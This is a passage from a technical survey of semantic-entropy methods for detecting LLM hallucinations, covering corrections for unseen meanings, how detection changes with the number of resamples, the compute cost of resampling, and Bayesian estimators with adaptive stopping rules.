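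The hybrid estimate of the alphabet size is the larger of $\hat S_{GT}$ and $U_{EigV}$. If every answer is a singleton, the estimate is $U_{EigV}$. The hybrid entropy uses the Chao–Shen formula but replaces the coverage with $k$ divided by this estimate. In the worked example, the hybrid entropy equals the Chao–Shen value of 1.42 unless $U_{EigV}$ is above 5.

To test the accuracy of the estimates, McCabe and colleagues used five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four question sets. Three were HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 and BioASQ. The fourth was POTATO, a set of 131 questions with several right answers each, such as "Name a continent on Earth". Nobody knows the true entropy, so they used the probability-weighted estimate from 100 resamples as the reference and measured how far the estimates from ten resamples were from it. The table gives the mean squared error for Gemma-2 9B:

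| Dataset | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| POTATO | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| BioASQ | 1.64 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The hybrid estimate had the lowest error in all twenty combinations of model and dataset. On BioASQ, the drop from 1.64 to 0.78 means the typical error fell from about 1.3 nats to 0.9, which is still large. The reference also leaves out meanings that 100 resamples missed, so the plug-in estimate's true shortfall is probably somewhat greater than these figures show.

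The hybrid estimate is sometimes too high. On three POTATO questions, almost all of Gemma-3 12B's answers had the same meaning, and the reference entropy was below 0.05. But a rare alternative appeared within the first ten resamples, and the hybrid estimate was about ten times the reference even when it used all 100. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) uses a gradual blend of the two counts, based on the estimated coverage, instead of choosing one. This improved both the counting of meanings and the detection of wrong answers, mostly at the smallest numbers of samples.

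### SENECA's self-consistent missing mass

SENECA, McCabe and Huang's estimator, keeps the Chao–Shen formula but replaces the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass. The replacement is based on the expected missing mass after $N$ draws from a known distribution, $\sum_c p_c(1-p_c)^N$, which sums each meaning's probability times its chance of never appearing.

The method begins with a guess $m$ for the missing mass. It multiplies the observed frequencies by $1-m$ and divides $m$ equally among an estimated number $v$ of unseen meanings. This gives a complete distribution, from which the expected missing mass follows. If the result equals the guess, the guess is self-consistent:

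$$m = \sum_{c}(1-m)\hat p_c\big(1-(1-m)\hat p_c\big)^N + m\Big(1-\frac{m}{v}\Big)^N$$

A computer finds the solution iteratively. If the sampled meanings appear 6, 2, 1 and 1 times and one meaning is unseen, $m$ is about 0.13 and the entropy estimate is 1.41. With five unseen meanings, $m$ rises to 0.25, but the entropy estimate rises only to 1.43. This small change fits McCabe and Huang's finding that different ways of estimating $v$ gave roughly interchangeable results.

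McCabe and Huang simulated 72 distributions from eight families, with 2 to 50 meanings each. They took ten draws from each distribution and repeated this 1,000 times. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) for two families. In the uneven family, the probability of the meaning ranked $r$ is proportional to $1/r^{1.5}$. James–Stein is an older estimator that pulls the observed frequencies towards equal shares.

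| Distribution | Meanings | Plug-in | James–Stein | Chao–Shen | SENECA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2–10 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Equal | 20–50 | 1.39 | 1.35 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Uneven | 2–10 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Uneven | 20–50 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

SENECA had the lowest error in every family when there were more meanings than draws. With ten meanings or fewer, which is probably usual for short factual answers, the corrections differed little.

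### Better estimates and better detection

A more accurate entropy estimate does not necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones any better, because the same bias on every question does not change their order or the AUROC. The plug-in estimate is too low by 0.10 on the known questions and by 0.11 on the guessed ones, so the bias hardly changes the gap between their entropies.

The bias grows with the number of meanings, so it can differ between questions. The true entropy is 0.67 for the question with a 0.6 to 0.4 split and 1.10 for the one with the long tail. With ten resamples, the plug-in estimate averages 0.62 on both, so the difference disappears. The Chao–Shen estimate averages 0.64 and 0.93, which recovers more than half of the difference. This helps detection only if the long tail reflects ignorance.

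At a fixed $N$, the plug-in, Chao–Shen and standard SENECA estimates depend only on the cluster sizes. Replacing one with another can therefore change the AUROC only where they rank the cluster sizes differently:

| Cluster sizes | Plug-in | Chao–Shen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 8, 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 7, 3 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 6, 4 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
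| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The only change of order here is that 8, 1, 1 moves above the two even splits.

Correcting this bias made little difference to detection in McCabe and Huang's tests. They tested five models with up to 32 billion parameters on six question sets, with ten resamples per question and at most 1,000 questions per set. SENECA, Chao–Shen, James–Stein and two other corrected estimators all had a slightly higher combined AUROC than the plug-in estimate. The five corrected estimators' AUROCs differed by at most about 0.00055, even though James–Stein's error in the simulations was sometimes more than twice SENECA's. $U_{EigV}$, which does not estimate entropy, had the highest AUROC.

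A correction may be more useful when the number of resamples varies between questions. The guessed question's plug-in estimate averages 0.79 with five resamples and 0.92 with ten, so an uncorrected score partly depends on how many resamples were drawn.

McCabe and colleagues' earlier comparison looks more favourable to corrections. They ranked eleven scores by how often each had a higher AUROC than the others, and allowed for the uncertainty in each AUROC:

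| Score | Range of ranks (95%) |
|---|---|
| $U_{EigV}$ | 1–3 |
| Kernel language entropy | 1–3 |
| Hybrid number of meanings | 1–4 |
| Entropy over texts, without clusters | 3–4 |
| Hybrid entropy | 4–5 |
| Nearest-neighbour entropy | 6 |
| Chao–Shen entropy | 7–11 |
| Good–Turing number of meanings | 7–11 |
| Observed number of meanings | 7–11 |
| Plug-in entropy | 7–11 |
| Probability-weighted semantic entropy | 7–11 |

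Hybrid entropy ranks above plug-in entropy, but Chao–Shen does not, even though it also reduced the estimation error considerably. Each of the five lowest-ranked scores gives the same value to every question whose answers form a single cluster. The six scores above them can still differ between such questions, because they use graded similarities between answers or, for the entropy over texts, differences in wording and token probabilities. This suggests that the hybrid's advantage comes mostly from the similarities and not from its allowance for unseen meanings. The ranks also don't show how large the differences between scores are, and they may be small.

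Breaking ties is probably not the whole explanation. In McCabe and Huang's experiment, a version of SENECA that uses $U_{EigV}$ as its number of meanings came third, ahead of kernel language entropy, even though it scores every single-cluster question zero and so leaves those questions tied.

Pawar and colleagues found almost no benefit from the hybrid correction. The table shows AUROC on GPT-5.4. The last column is von Neumann entropy, which is computed from the similarities between answers, without clusters.

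| Dataset | Standard | Hybrid | Von Neumann |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA Omni Finance | 0.507 | 0.507 | 0.538 |
| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.634 | 0.629 |
| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.628 | 0.668 |
| SQuAD | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.549 |
| Cheque Generation | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.774 |
| Financial Summaries | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.750 |
| Long-Text QA | 0.620 | 0.595 | 0.620 |

On GPT-4.1-mini, the hybrid score was 0.035 lower than the standard one on AA Omni Finance and 0.020 higher on the cheques. Each dataset had at most 200 questions, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. On AmbigQA, for example, the 95% interval for the hybrid score ran from 0.52 to 0.69.

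The two groups also computed $U_{EigV}$ differently. McCabe and colleagues add up fractions, so slight differences between answers raise the total. Pawar and colleagues count the eigenvalues below 0.1, which gives a whole number. Ten answers similar enough to form one cluster normally have only one such eigenvalue, so the correction leaves their entropy at zero. Pawar and colleagues' results therefore do not test the part of the hybrid method that may have helped most in the earlier study.

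### What a correction can do when all answers agree

When a question's ten resamples form a single cluster, there are no singletons, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero. The Miller–Madow correction is also zero, because $k - 1 = 0$. McCabe and Huang prove that SENECA gives the same result as the plug-in estimate in this case. No formula based on cluster sizes alone can tell such questions apart, since each has the same single cluster of ten. A Bayesian estimate can be above zero when all answers agree, but it also needs further information to distinguish these questions.

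The original hybrid method gets that information from the entailment probabilities. Suppose the answers to each of two questions form a single cluster, but the average entailment probability between answers is 0.99 for the first question and 0.80 for the second. If all pairs within a question are equally similar, $U_{EigV}$ is 1.01 for the first and 1.22 for the second, and the hybrid entropy is 0.01 and 0.16. This breaks the tie between the questions without finding any new meanings. If the model repeats a wrong answer in identical words, all the similarities are at their maximum and the hybrid entropy stays at zero.

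Lower similarity within a cluster may reflect real doubt, such as a detail that changes from one answer to the next, or only freer wording. Pawar and colleagues' results for von Neumann entropy on Financial Summaries, where nearly all hallucinated answers were single-cluster cases, suggest that this depends on the model. The AUROC was 0.750 for GPT-5.4, 0.468 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.306 for Llama 3.3 70B. The Llama result means that its wrong answers usually had more similar resamples than its right ones. Anyone who wants to use such a score to break ties should first check, on labelled answers from the same model, that lower similarity goes with wrong answers.

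## How much detection improves as samples are added

Detection usually improves quickly over the first few resamples and then levels off, because averaging reduces the random error in each question's score but not the real differences between questions. Where it levels off depends on the task, the model and the score, and in some experiments adding samples does not improve detection.

### Where the curves level off

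Manakul and colleagues published an early curve of detection against sample count for long text. They had GPT-3 write 238 biographies of about 185 tokens each and scored every sentence by comparing it with up to 20 resampled passages. Human annotators rated the sentences for accuracy. The researchers measured detection as the rank correlation between the biographies' average scores and their human ratings (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation).

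Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, tested short answers to 1,000 questions from each of six sets, covering arithmetic, multiple choice and general knowledge. They drew 15 resamples per question from each of four models, then recomputed each score using 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 of them. Pawar and colleagues tried six sample counts between 3 and 20. All three groups sampled at $T = 1$.

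| Source | Model and task | Score | $N$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manakul and colleagues | GPT-3, biographies | ChatGPT checks each sentence | 4 to 20 | Correlation rises from 0.764 to 0.783 |
| Bouchard and Chauhan | GPT-4o, CommonsenseQA | Five agreement scores | 1 to 15 | AUROC rises from 0.54–0.57 to 0.75–0.80 |
| Bouchard and Chauhan | Gemini 1.5 Flash, CommonsenseQA and ARC | Five agreement scores | 1 to 15 | AUROC stays at 0.46–0.56 |
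| Pawar and colleagues | Six text datasets | Semantic, token-based and trained detectors | 3 to 20 | Average AUROC is highest at 10 |

Bouchard and Chauhan found that the gains from adding samples shrank in most of their 24 combinations of model and question set. They say the earlier results in *Semantic Uncertainty* and in the papers by Lin and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues show the same pattern. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) also reports strongly diminishing returns for long answers, and no gain where the AUROC was close to 0.5.

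A few resamples were enough for the biographies. Going from four to 20 raised the correlation by only 0.019, less than its margin of error of about 0.05 with 238 passages. One reason is that each passage's score averages over about eight sentences, which cancels some of the random error, though not all, because the sentences share the same resamples. The method of comparison mattered more than the number of samples. ChatGPT with four resamples did better than an entailment classifier with 20, which reached a correlation of 0.738.

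The SelfCheckGPT variant that counts words needed the most resamples before its performance levelled off. It looks for the word in a sentence that occurs least often in the resampled passages, and a few passages give a poor estimate of how rare a word is.

By contrast, BERTScore, which compares two texts by matching their words by vector similarity, did not improve with more resamples in seven of Bouchard and Chauhan's 24 combinations. They suggest that the word-by-word comparison is the cause. Two contradictory answers that share most of their words still have a high similarity, and averaging more such similarities does not make the contradiction easier to detect.

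Adding resamples did not improve detection for Gemini 1.5 Flash on the two multiple-choice sets because the model almost never changed its answer. On CommonsenseQA, 99% of its resamples matched the original answer exactly. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the figure rounds to 100%, so at most about 75 of the 15,000 resamples differed. Nearly all the questions therefore got the same score, whether the detector used one resample or 15.

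### Rare disagreement needs more resamples

GPT-4o also usually repeated its answers on CommonsenseQA, with an exact-match rate of 90%, yet its AUROC rose by more than 0.2. An example with invented rates shows how this can happen. Suppose each resample disagrees with a wrong answer 18% of the time and with a right one 8% of the time. If four in five answers are right, the average match rate is 90%, the same as GPT-4o's.

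How the disagreement is distributed makes a large difference. It could be spread evenly, so that every wrong answer has the 18% rate and every right answer the 8% rate. Or it could be concentrated, so that 30% of wrong answers and 13% of right ones meet disagreement 60% of the time, and the rest never do. The averages are the same, but the AUROC curves are not:

| $N$ | Spread evenly | Concentrated |
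|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.58 |

With one resample, most questions get the same score because the resample agrees with the original answer. If disagreement is spread evenly across questions, more resamples gradually break these ties. If it is concentrated in certain questions, three resamples find nearly all the questions whose answers vary at all, and the remaining errors go undetected.

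GPT-4o's measured results at 1 and 15 resamples are close to the evenly spread column. This suggests that many of its wrong answers had a small chance of changing. The true curve must level off below 1 because some errors never change.

More resamples may therefore still be useful even when the match rate is high. A small pilot with 15 or 20 resamples per question can show whether disagreement keeps appearing on new questions as $N$ grows or only on the same few.

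### Do five resamples nearly match ten?

Several recent evaluations use five resamples to save computation. *OpenHalDet* draws five at $T = 1$ and top-p 0.9, and reuses them for every detector that needs them. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) uses five instead of the usual ten because it tests small models for phones and laptops, where computing power is limited.

The claim that five resamples nearly match ten is often reasonable for AUROC. In the earlier model of random error, where wrong answers had clearly higher scores on average, the AUROC was 0.76 with five and 0.79 with ten. The biographies suggest that long passages may need even fewer. But the claim fails when disagreement is rare and spread over many questions. In the example above, going from five to ten raises the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.74, about as much as many improvements to the scoring method do.

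Five resamples also work much less well than ten when the user can tolerate few false alarms. In the earlier example with a 5% limit, five resamples caught 50% of wrong answers and ten caught 83%, a difference that an AUROC comparison can hide.

Pawar and colleagues' sweep supports ten resamples as a default, but not strongly. The best number of resamples differed between datasets, but each dataset had at most 200 questions, so chance alone could have caused the differences even if the true curves were flat between 5 and 20. Pawar and colleagues also chose the similarity cut-off for clustering in advance, probably using their default of ten resamples, which might slightly favour that number.

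On handwritten cheques, more resamples generally improved the best semantic score for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, while the detectors that use token probabilities changed comparatively little. This fits the idea that token probabilities already provide some of the information that a semantic score gets from additional answers. Pawar and colleagues report this sweep separately because they could not fully check the outside program that scored it.

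Mittal and Mittal's data are too sparse to show how much detection improves as samples are added. Their two compressed three-billion-parameter models answered only 12 (6.0%) and 5 (2.5%) of 200 TriviaQA questions correctly. For Llama 3.2 3B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.691, with an interval from 0.499 to 0.859. That interval is several times wider than any likely difference between five resamples and ten.

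A team that already has labelled answers needs little extra work to compare detection with five and ten resamples. It can draw 15 resamples per question once, as Bouchard and Chauhan did, and compute the AUROC from random subsets of each size. Averaging over many subsets removes most of the variation caused by which resamples are picked, but the comparison still needs a few hundred labelled questions.

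Changing $N$ later also means setting a new threshold, even for scores that always run from 0 to 1. Bouchard and Chauhan compute semantic entropy over the scored answer and its $N$ resamples, then divide by the maximum, $\ln(N+1)$. If the answers split evenly between two meanings, the result is 0.39 with five resamples and 0.30 with nine.

### Errors that more resamples cannot reveal

Among the hallucinated answers in Pawar and colleagues' tests, the share whose resamples all had one meaning ranged from 39% on AmbigQA to 99% on Financial Summaries. These ties at zero limit the AUROC that standard semantic entropy can reach. Let $h$ be the share of wrong answers that score zero and $c$ the share of right answers that do. Even if the detector ranks every other pair correctly,

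$$\text{AUROC} \le (1-h) + \frac{hc}{2} \le 1 - \frac{h}{2}$$

The term $1-h$ is the share of wrong answers with some disagreement. At best, these outrank every right answer. The term $hc/2$ is the half credit for ties between wrong and right answers at zero. The final limit, $1 - h/2$, applies when every right answer scores zero.

For Financial Summaries, this limit is 0.505, and GPT-4.1-mini's measured AUROC was 0.504. For AmbigQA, the limit is 0.805, well above the measured 0.631, so single-cluster errors are not the only problem there. Correct answers on AmbigQA also vary.

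These shares depend on the number of resamples, so drawing more can raise the limit if another meaning has some chance of appearing. For a question with a dominant meaning, the chance that 20 resamples all agree is about the square of the chance that ten do. The average of these squares across questions is never less than the square of the average, so doubling from ten resamples to 20 could reduce the single-cluster share on AmbigQA from 39% to about 15% at the lowest, which would raise the limit to 0.92. On Financial Summaries, the share could fall only from 99% to 98%, which would raise the limit to 0.51.

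Pawar and colleagues' vector-based clustering may cause some of these cases, because two summaries that differ in one figure can have very similar vectors. In one of their examples, from AA Omni Finance, the correct answer was "December 15, 2022" and the model changed only the year, to 2021. If a clustering method groups such answers together, it misses real disagreement. Drawing more resamples does not fix this, but a stricter comparison might.

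Token probabilities can help break the ties. Pawar and colleagues' TopK score adds the average uncertainty over candidate tokens to the variation in average log-probability between resamples. Among single-cluster cases, its median was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven datasets. However, 21% to 56% of the wrong single-cluster answers scored below the median right answer, depending on the dataset, compared with about 50% for a score with no information.

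On the cheques, GPT-5.4's AUROC was 0.812 with TopK and 0.500 with standard semantic entropy. The results on Financial Summaries were much less reliable. TopK's AUROC for GPT-4.1-mini was 0.611 in one run and 0.309 after Pawar and colleagues regenerated the answers.

In long texts, an early error can also make later ones look certain. Once a model has wrongly written that someone studied law in Vienna, it may invent a Viennese law firm to match. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for those that began a run of errors. For the 8B model, it averaged 0.167 for the later claims and 0.255 for the first ones. The later claims were also far more common, at 10,900 compared with 2,858.

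This comparison covers only false claims. If entropy also falls for true claims later in a text, a detector might still rank the later claims correctly, but a single threshold for the whole text would miss more of the later errors. Resamples that continue from the existing text build on its false statements, however many the user draws. Fresh passages written from the original prompt, like those in SelfCheckGPT, may start with a different statement and so contradict the whole run of errors.

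### The cost of extra resamples

Each question needs one scored answer and $N$ resamples. Comparing each resample with the scored answer takes $N$ comparisons, so this cost grows in step with the number of resamples. Clustering can take more, because each new answer may have to be compared with a member of every existing cluster:

| Resamples | Answers generated | Comparisons with the scored answer | Clustering, one meaning | Clustering, all different |
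|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 45 |
| 20 | 21 | 20 | 19 | 190 |

The last column is $N(N-1)/2$, the number of distinct pairs. Clustering needs that many comparisons only if every answer has a different meaning. The ten Sotorasib answers, split 5, 4 and 1, need 13 if the clusters first appear in that order. Scores that use the similarity of every pair, such as $U_{EigV}$, always need all 45 for ten answers. Entailment has a direction, so a method that checks whether each answer entails the other runs its classifier up to twice per pair.

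Mittal and Mittal state that all sampling detectors need $M$ generations and $M$ comparisons, where $M$ is the number of resamples. This is right for checking the scored answer against each resample but can be too low for semantic entropy. The comparison that needed the least compute measured word overlap between the scored answer and the resamples, without an entailment model. On TriviaQA its AUROC was 0.836 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.873 for Qwen2.5 3B, statistically indistinguishable from the scores that needed more compute. Short answers suit this method because there are few ways to phrase them.

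Vectors also reduce the number of model calls needed to compare pairs. For ten answers, the program makes ten calls, one to compute each vector, and then finds all 45 similarities with simple arithmetic. However, as described above, the vectors may hardly differ when a single digit changes.

For long text, the number of claims multiplies the number of comparisons. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims and the user draws ten resamples of similar length. Bouchard and colleagues describe several ways to compare them:

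- Checking each claim against each complete resample takes 200 entailment checks.
- Splitting the resamples into claims as well, and looking for the closest match to each original claim, takes up to 4,000 comparisons.
- Turning each claim into a question and sampling 11 answers to it takes 220 additional short answers, as well as the work of writing the questions and comparing the answers.

Checking each claim against the complete resamples consistently did as well as or better than the more complex methods, which make more comparisons. Even this method, which needs the least computation, requires more checks as resamples are added. Manakul and colleagues' biographies have about eight sentences each, so a language model has to make about 160 checks per passage with 20 resamples but only about 32 with four.

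### Parallel generation and shared prompts

Resamples do not depend on one another, so a server with enough memory can generate them all at the same time. The user then waits only as long as the slowest answer takes, though the model still generates the tokens within each answer one after another. Running the resamples in parallel does not reduce the total number of generated tokens, and many commercial services charge by the token.

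The scored answer and the resamples also share a prompt. If the software keeps the intermediate results from processing the prompt, it can use them for every answer. For a 2,000-token document and 20-token answers, the calculation is:

| Resamples | Tokens processed, no reuse | Tokens processed, prompt reused |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12,120 | 2,120 |
| 10 | 22,220 | 2,220 |

Going from five resamples to ten increases the number of tokens by 83% without prompt reuse and by 5% with it. Token counts are only a rough guide to computing time, because a model can process a prompt's tokens together but must generate an answer's tokens one at a time. Reuse also saves little when the answers are much longer than the prompt. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer to a one-line question, ten resamples require nearly twice as many tokens as five, with or without reuse.

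The comparisons can also run in parallel. A program can check each resample against the scored answer as soon as that resample is complete. Clustering answers one at a time causes a delay, because the program has to place earlier answers before it knows which clusters exist. Comparing all pairs at once avoids this delay but requires $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons.

Even with these savings, repeated sampling may not be worth the extra time. *OpenHalDet* measures how long detectors take to process 100 answers, including the time to generate the resamples. With Llama 3.2 3B, detectors that needed repeated generations consistently took longer than those that used a single answer, and how much they helped depended on the task.

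On question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity, which uses only the token probabilities of the scored answer, had an average AUROC of 0.760. With five resamples, the version of SelfCheckGPT that uses an entailment classifier reached 0.737 and semantic entropy reached 0.625. On programming tasks with Llama 3.2 3B, word overlap between resamples reached 0.719, compared with 0.544 for perplexity. But asking the same model whether its answer was correct reached 0.774 without any resamples.

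Before increasing $N$ from five to ten, a developer should therefore compare the gain with that from adding a single-answer score to the existing five resamples. A developer can also get more information from each sample, as beam search does when token probabilities are available and as Bayesian estimates of semantic entropy are designed to do.

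## Bayesian estimates and a variable number of samples

The plug-in estimate of entropy is zero whether two resamples match or ten do, although ten are much stronger evidence of low entropy. Ciosek and colleagues account for this with a Bayesian estimator, which starts with a prior distribution over the probabilities of the meanings and updates it after each resample. The variance of the updated distribution can help decide when to stop sampling.

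### From counts to expected entropy

Suppose for now that the number of possible meanings, $K$, is known. The belief is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. Every meaning starts with the same prior weight, $\alpha$, and each resample adds one to the weight of its meaning. With $n_j$ for the number of resamples that have meaning $j$,

$$(p_1, \dots, p_K) \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha + n_1, \dots, \alpha + n_K)$$

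The estimate is the average entropy over all the probabilities that this belief allows:

$$\mathbb{E}[H] = \psi(1 + K\alpha + N) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha + n_j}{K\alpha + N}\,\psi(1 + \alpha + n_j)$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function. The difference between its values at two positive whole numbers is a sum of fractions, such as $\psi(5) - \psi(2) = \frac12 + \frac13 + \frac14$.

With two meanings and $\alpha = 1$, every split of the probability is equally plausible at first. Two agreeing resamples change the weights to 3 and 1, which gives

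$$\psi(5) - \tfrac34\psi(4) - \tfrac14\psi(2) = \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac14\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right) \approx 0.46$$

The same calculation for other counts gives:

| Resamples | Weights | Plug-in | Expected entropy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2, 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.035 |
| Two, agreeing | 3, 1 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.040 |
| Two, different | 2, 2 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.016 |
| Ten, agreeing | 11, 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.026 |

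The expected entropy is 0.50 before any sampling and is still 0.50 after one resample, because the first answer always has some meaning and its count therefore provides no information about how the probability is spread. Questions whose ten resamples all agree still tie, at 0.25 instead of zero.

### Bounds from sequence probabilities

To separate such questions, Ciosek and colleagues use the probability of each sampled text. A meaning must be at least as probable as all of its distinct sampled wordings together:

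$$p_j \ge \sum_{\text{distinct } y \text{ with meaning } j} p(y \mid x)$$

If the model gives "KRAS G12D" a probability of 0.30 and "The G12D mutant of KRAS" 0.12, their shared meaning has a probability of at least 0.42. Sampling either text again increases the sample count but doesn't raise this lower bound.

The estimator discards every list of probabilities that breaks a bound, and averages the entropy over the rest. No simple formula exists for this average, so a program draws random lists that satisfy the bounds and weights them by the Dirichlet belief. Ciosek and colleagues needed over a week on one graphics processor to generate their answers, but only about 12 minutes on an ordinary processor to estimate the entropies.

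Suppose two resamples for one question are identical, and the model generates that text with probability 0.95. Two resamples for another question are also identical, but their text has probability 0.30. With two possible meanings and $\alpha = 1$, the expected entropies are 0.11 and 0.46, although the plug-in estimate is zero for both.

The probabilities must describe the distribution that produced the resamples. On the known question from the earlier examples, the top answer has probability 0.9 at $T = 1$ but only 0.68 at $T = 2$, so 0.9 would be a false lower bound for samples drawn at $T = 2$. Ciosek and colleagues also found that the original semantic entropy code left out the probability of the tokens that end an answer, so the probabilities of the sampled texts sometimes added up to more than one, which would make the bounds impossible to satisfy.

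### An unknown number of meanings

In practice $K$ differs between questions. Ciosek and colleagues estimate how common each value is from 200 training questions, then rule out values smaller than the number of meanings already seen. (Their formula uses a strict inequality, which would also rule out the case where every meaning has appeared, but the surrounding text makes clear that they mean "at least".) They compute the expected entropy for each remaining $K$ and average the results. The variance has two parts:

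$$\text{Var}[H] = \mathbb{E}_K\big[\text{Var}[H \mid K]\big] + \text{Var}_K\big[\mathbb{E}[H \mid K]\big]$$

The second part of the variance comes from not knowing $K$. Suppose one and two meanings are equally likely in advance, and two resamples agree. Ignoring the bounds, the expected entropy is 0.23, halfway between 0 for one meaning and 0.46 for two. The variance is 0.072, and most of it comes from the second part.

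This belief depends only on how many meanings have appeared. A full Bayesian calculation would also use how often each one appeared. In this example, after ten agreeing resamples, it would raise the probability of a single meaning from 50% to 85%, but the published formula leaves it at 50%.

### When to stop sampling

The adaptive rule is to keep sampling while the variance of the entropy belief is above a limit, $\gamma$. The paper's equation and pseudocode both reverse the inequality, so that sampling would continue until the variance rose above $\gamma$. The intended direction is clear from the explanation beside the equation, according to which a larger $\gamma$ means fewer samples but less precise estimates.

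This example follows an easy question, which asks for the capital of France, and a hard one. Both use two possible meanings, $\alpha = 1$ and an invented limit of 0.02.

| Question | New resample (probability of its text) | Expected entropy | Variance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Paris (0.95) | 0.11 | 0.003 | Stop |
| Hard | G12D (0.30) | 0.50 | 0.037 | Continue |
| Hard | G12D, same text (0.30) | 0.46 | 0.040 | Continue |
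| Hard | G12C (0.20) | 0.64 | 0.003 | Stop |

On the easy question, sampling stops after one resample because at most 5% of the probability can belong to other answers. On the hard question, the first two resamples agree, but up to 70% of the probability could still belong to other answers, so sampling continues. After the third, the probability of G12D must be between 0.3 and 0.8, and every split in that range has an entropy of at least 0.50.

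Without the bounds, the rule would draw extra samples for the questions on which the model is most consistent, the opposite of what its designers intended. With the same limit and counts alone, two different answers would end the sampling immediately, while unanimous answers would continue until there were 14. The bounds are therefore essential to the rule as well as useful for improving the score, and they cannot be obtained from a service that returns only text.

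### Measured savings

Ciosek and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 24B on TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and SVAMP. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, and changing it to 0.1 or 1 made little difference for Llama 2 on TriviaQA. The table shows AUROC with a fixed number of resamples, averaged over the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

| Resamples | Bayesian | Plug-in | Probability-weighted |
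|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.703 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.749 | 0.677 | 0.685 |
| 5 | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.765 |

The Bayesian estimate beat the plug-in estimate in all twelve combinations with both two and five resamples, but its average lead fell from 0.07 with two to less than 0.02 with five. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, the Bayesian estimate with two resamples (0.737) did about as well as the plug-in estimate with five (0.734). For Mistral on the same questions, the plug-in estimate matched the Bayesian estimate by six resamples.

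With one resample, the other two estimates are always zero, so they cannot rank the questions. The Bayesian estimate can rank them only because of the bound. The rest of the formula is the same for every question, so the score is a transformed version of the resample's probability, and no meanings need comparing. The log-likelihood of the scored answer is therefore also worth trying, since it needs no resamples. It averaged 0.637 across the twelve combinations, below the Bayesian score with one resample, but for Mistral it did better on three of the four datasets.

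The paper reports reaching the same AUROC as Farquhar and colleagues with 59% of the samples they used. The abstract in the journal's listing gives 53%. The introduction presents the variable number of samples as a way to increase efficiency further, but does not give its share of the saving. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) combine a similar variance limit with a guided search for different meanings. They report using about 50% fewer samples on four question-answering datasets when the budget is small.

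These savings may not carry over to other settings. Ciosek and colleagues drew all resamples at $T = 1$ and did not tune the temperature, because generating new answers was expensive. A lower temperature would usually tighten the bounds and stop sampling sooner, but part of that apparent certainty would come from the temperature.

The bounds also become useless for long answers if, as in the beam search example, every wording has a probability close to zero. The belief about $K$ must be learned from questions that resemble the real ones. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), a model wrote formal specifications for 161 programming tasks. The average plug-in entropy rose from 1.00 nats with five samples to 2.20 with 50, and it was still rising. A belief learned from short factual questions would probably allow for far too few meanings for such tasks.

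### Stopping rules for majority voting

Most research on stopping sampling early is about self-consistency, not hallucination detection. In self-consistency, a model answers a reasoning problem many times and the system returns the most common answer. Sampling can stop once it is clear which answer will be most common.

Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, compare the counts of the two leading answers, $v_1$ and $v_2$. Their rule starts with a uniform belief about the leader's share of these votes, $\theta$, and stops when

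$$P(\theta > 0.5 \mid v_1, v_2) > 0.95, \qquad \theta \sim \text{Beta}(v_1 + 1,\; v_2 + 1)$$

If every answer agrees, this probability is $1 - 0.5^{\,v_1+1}$. It is 0.94 after three answers and 0.97 after four, so the rule stops at four. If one answer differs, the rule stops once the most common answer has appeared six times.

In tests on 17 reasoning and programming datasets with three models, the rule reduced the number of samples by a factor of 3.3 on average and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. But most of these comparisons started from 40 samples per question. A hallucination detector that draws ten could save at most 60% of them, because the rule never stops before the fourth answer.

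Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, save further samples by learning from similar problems how concentrated the model's answers usually are. With two possible answers whose probabilities are $p_1$ and $1 - p_1$, the required lead for an error rate of $\delta$ is

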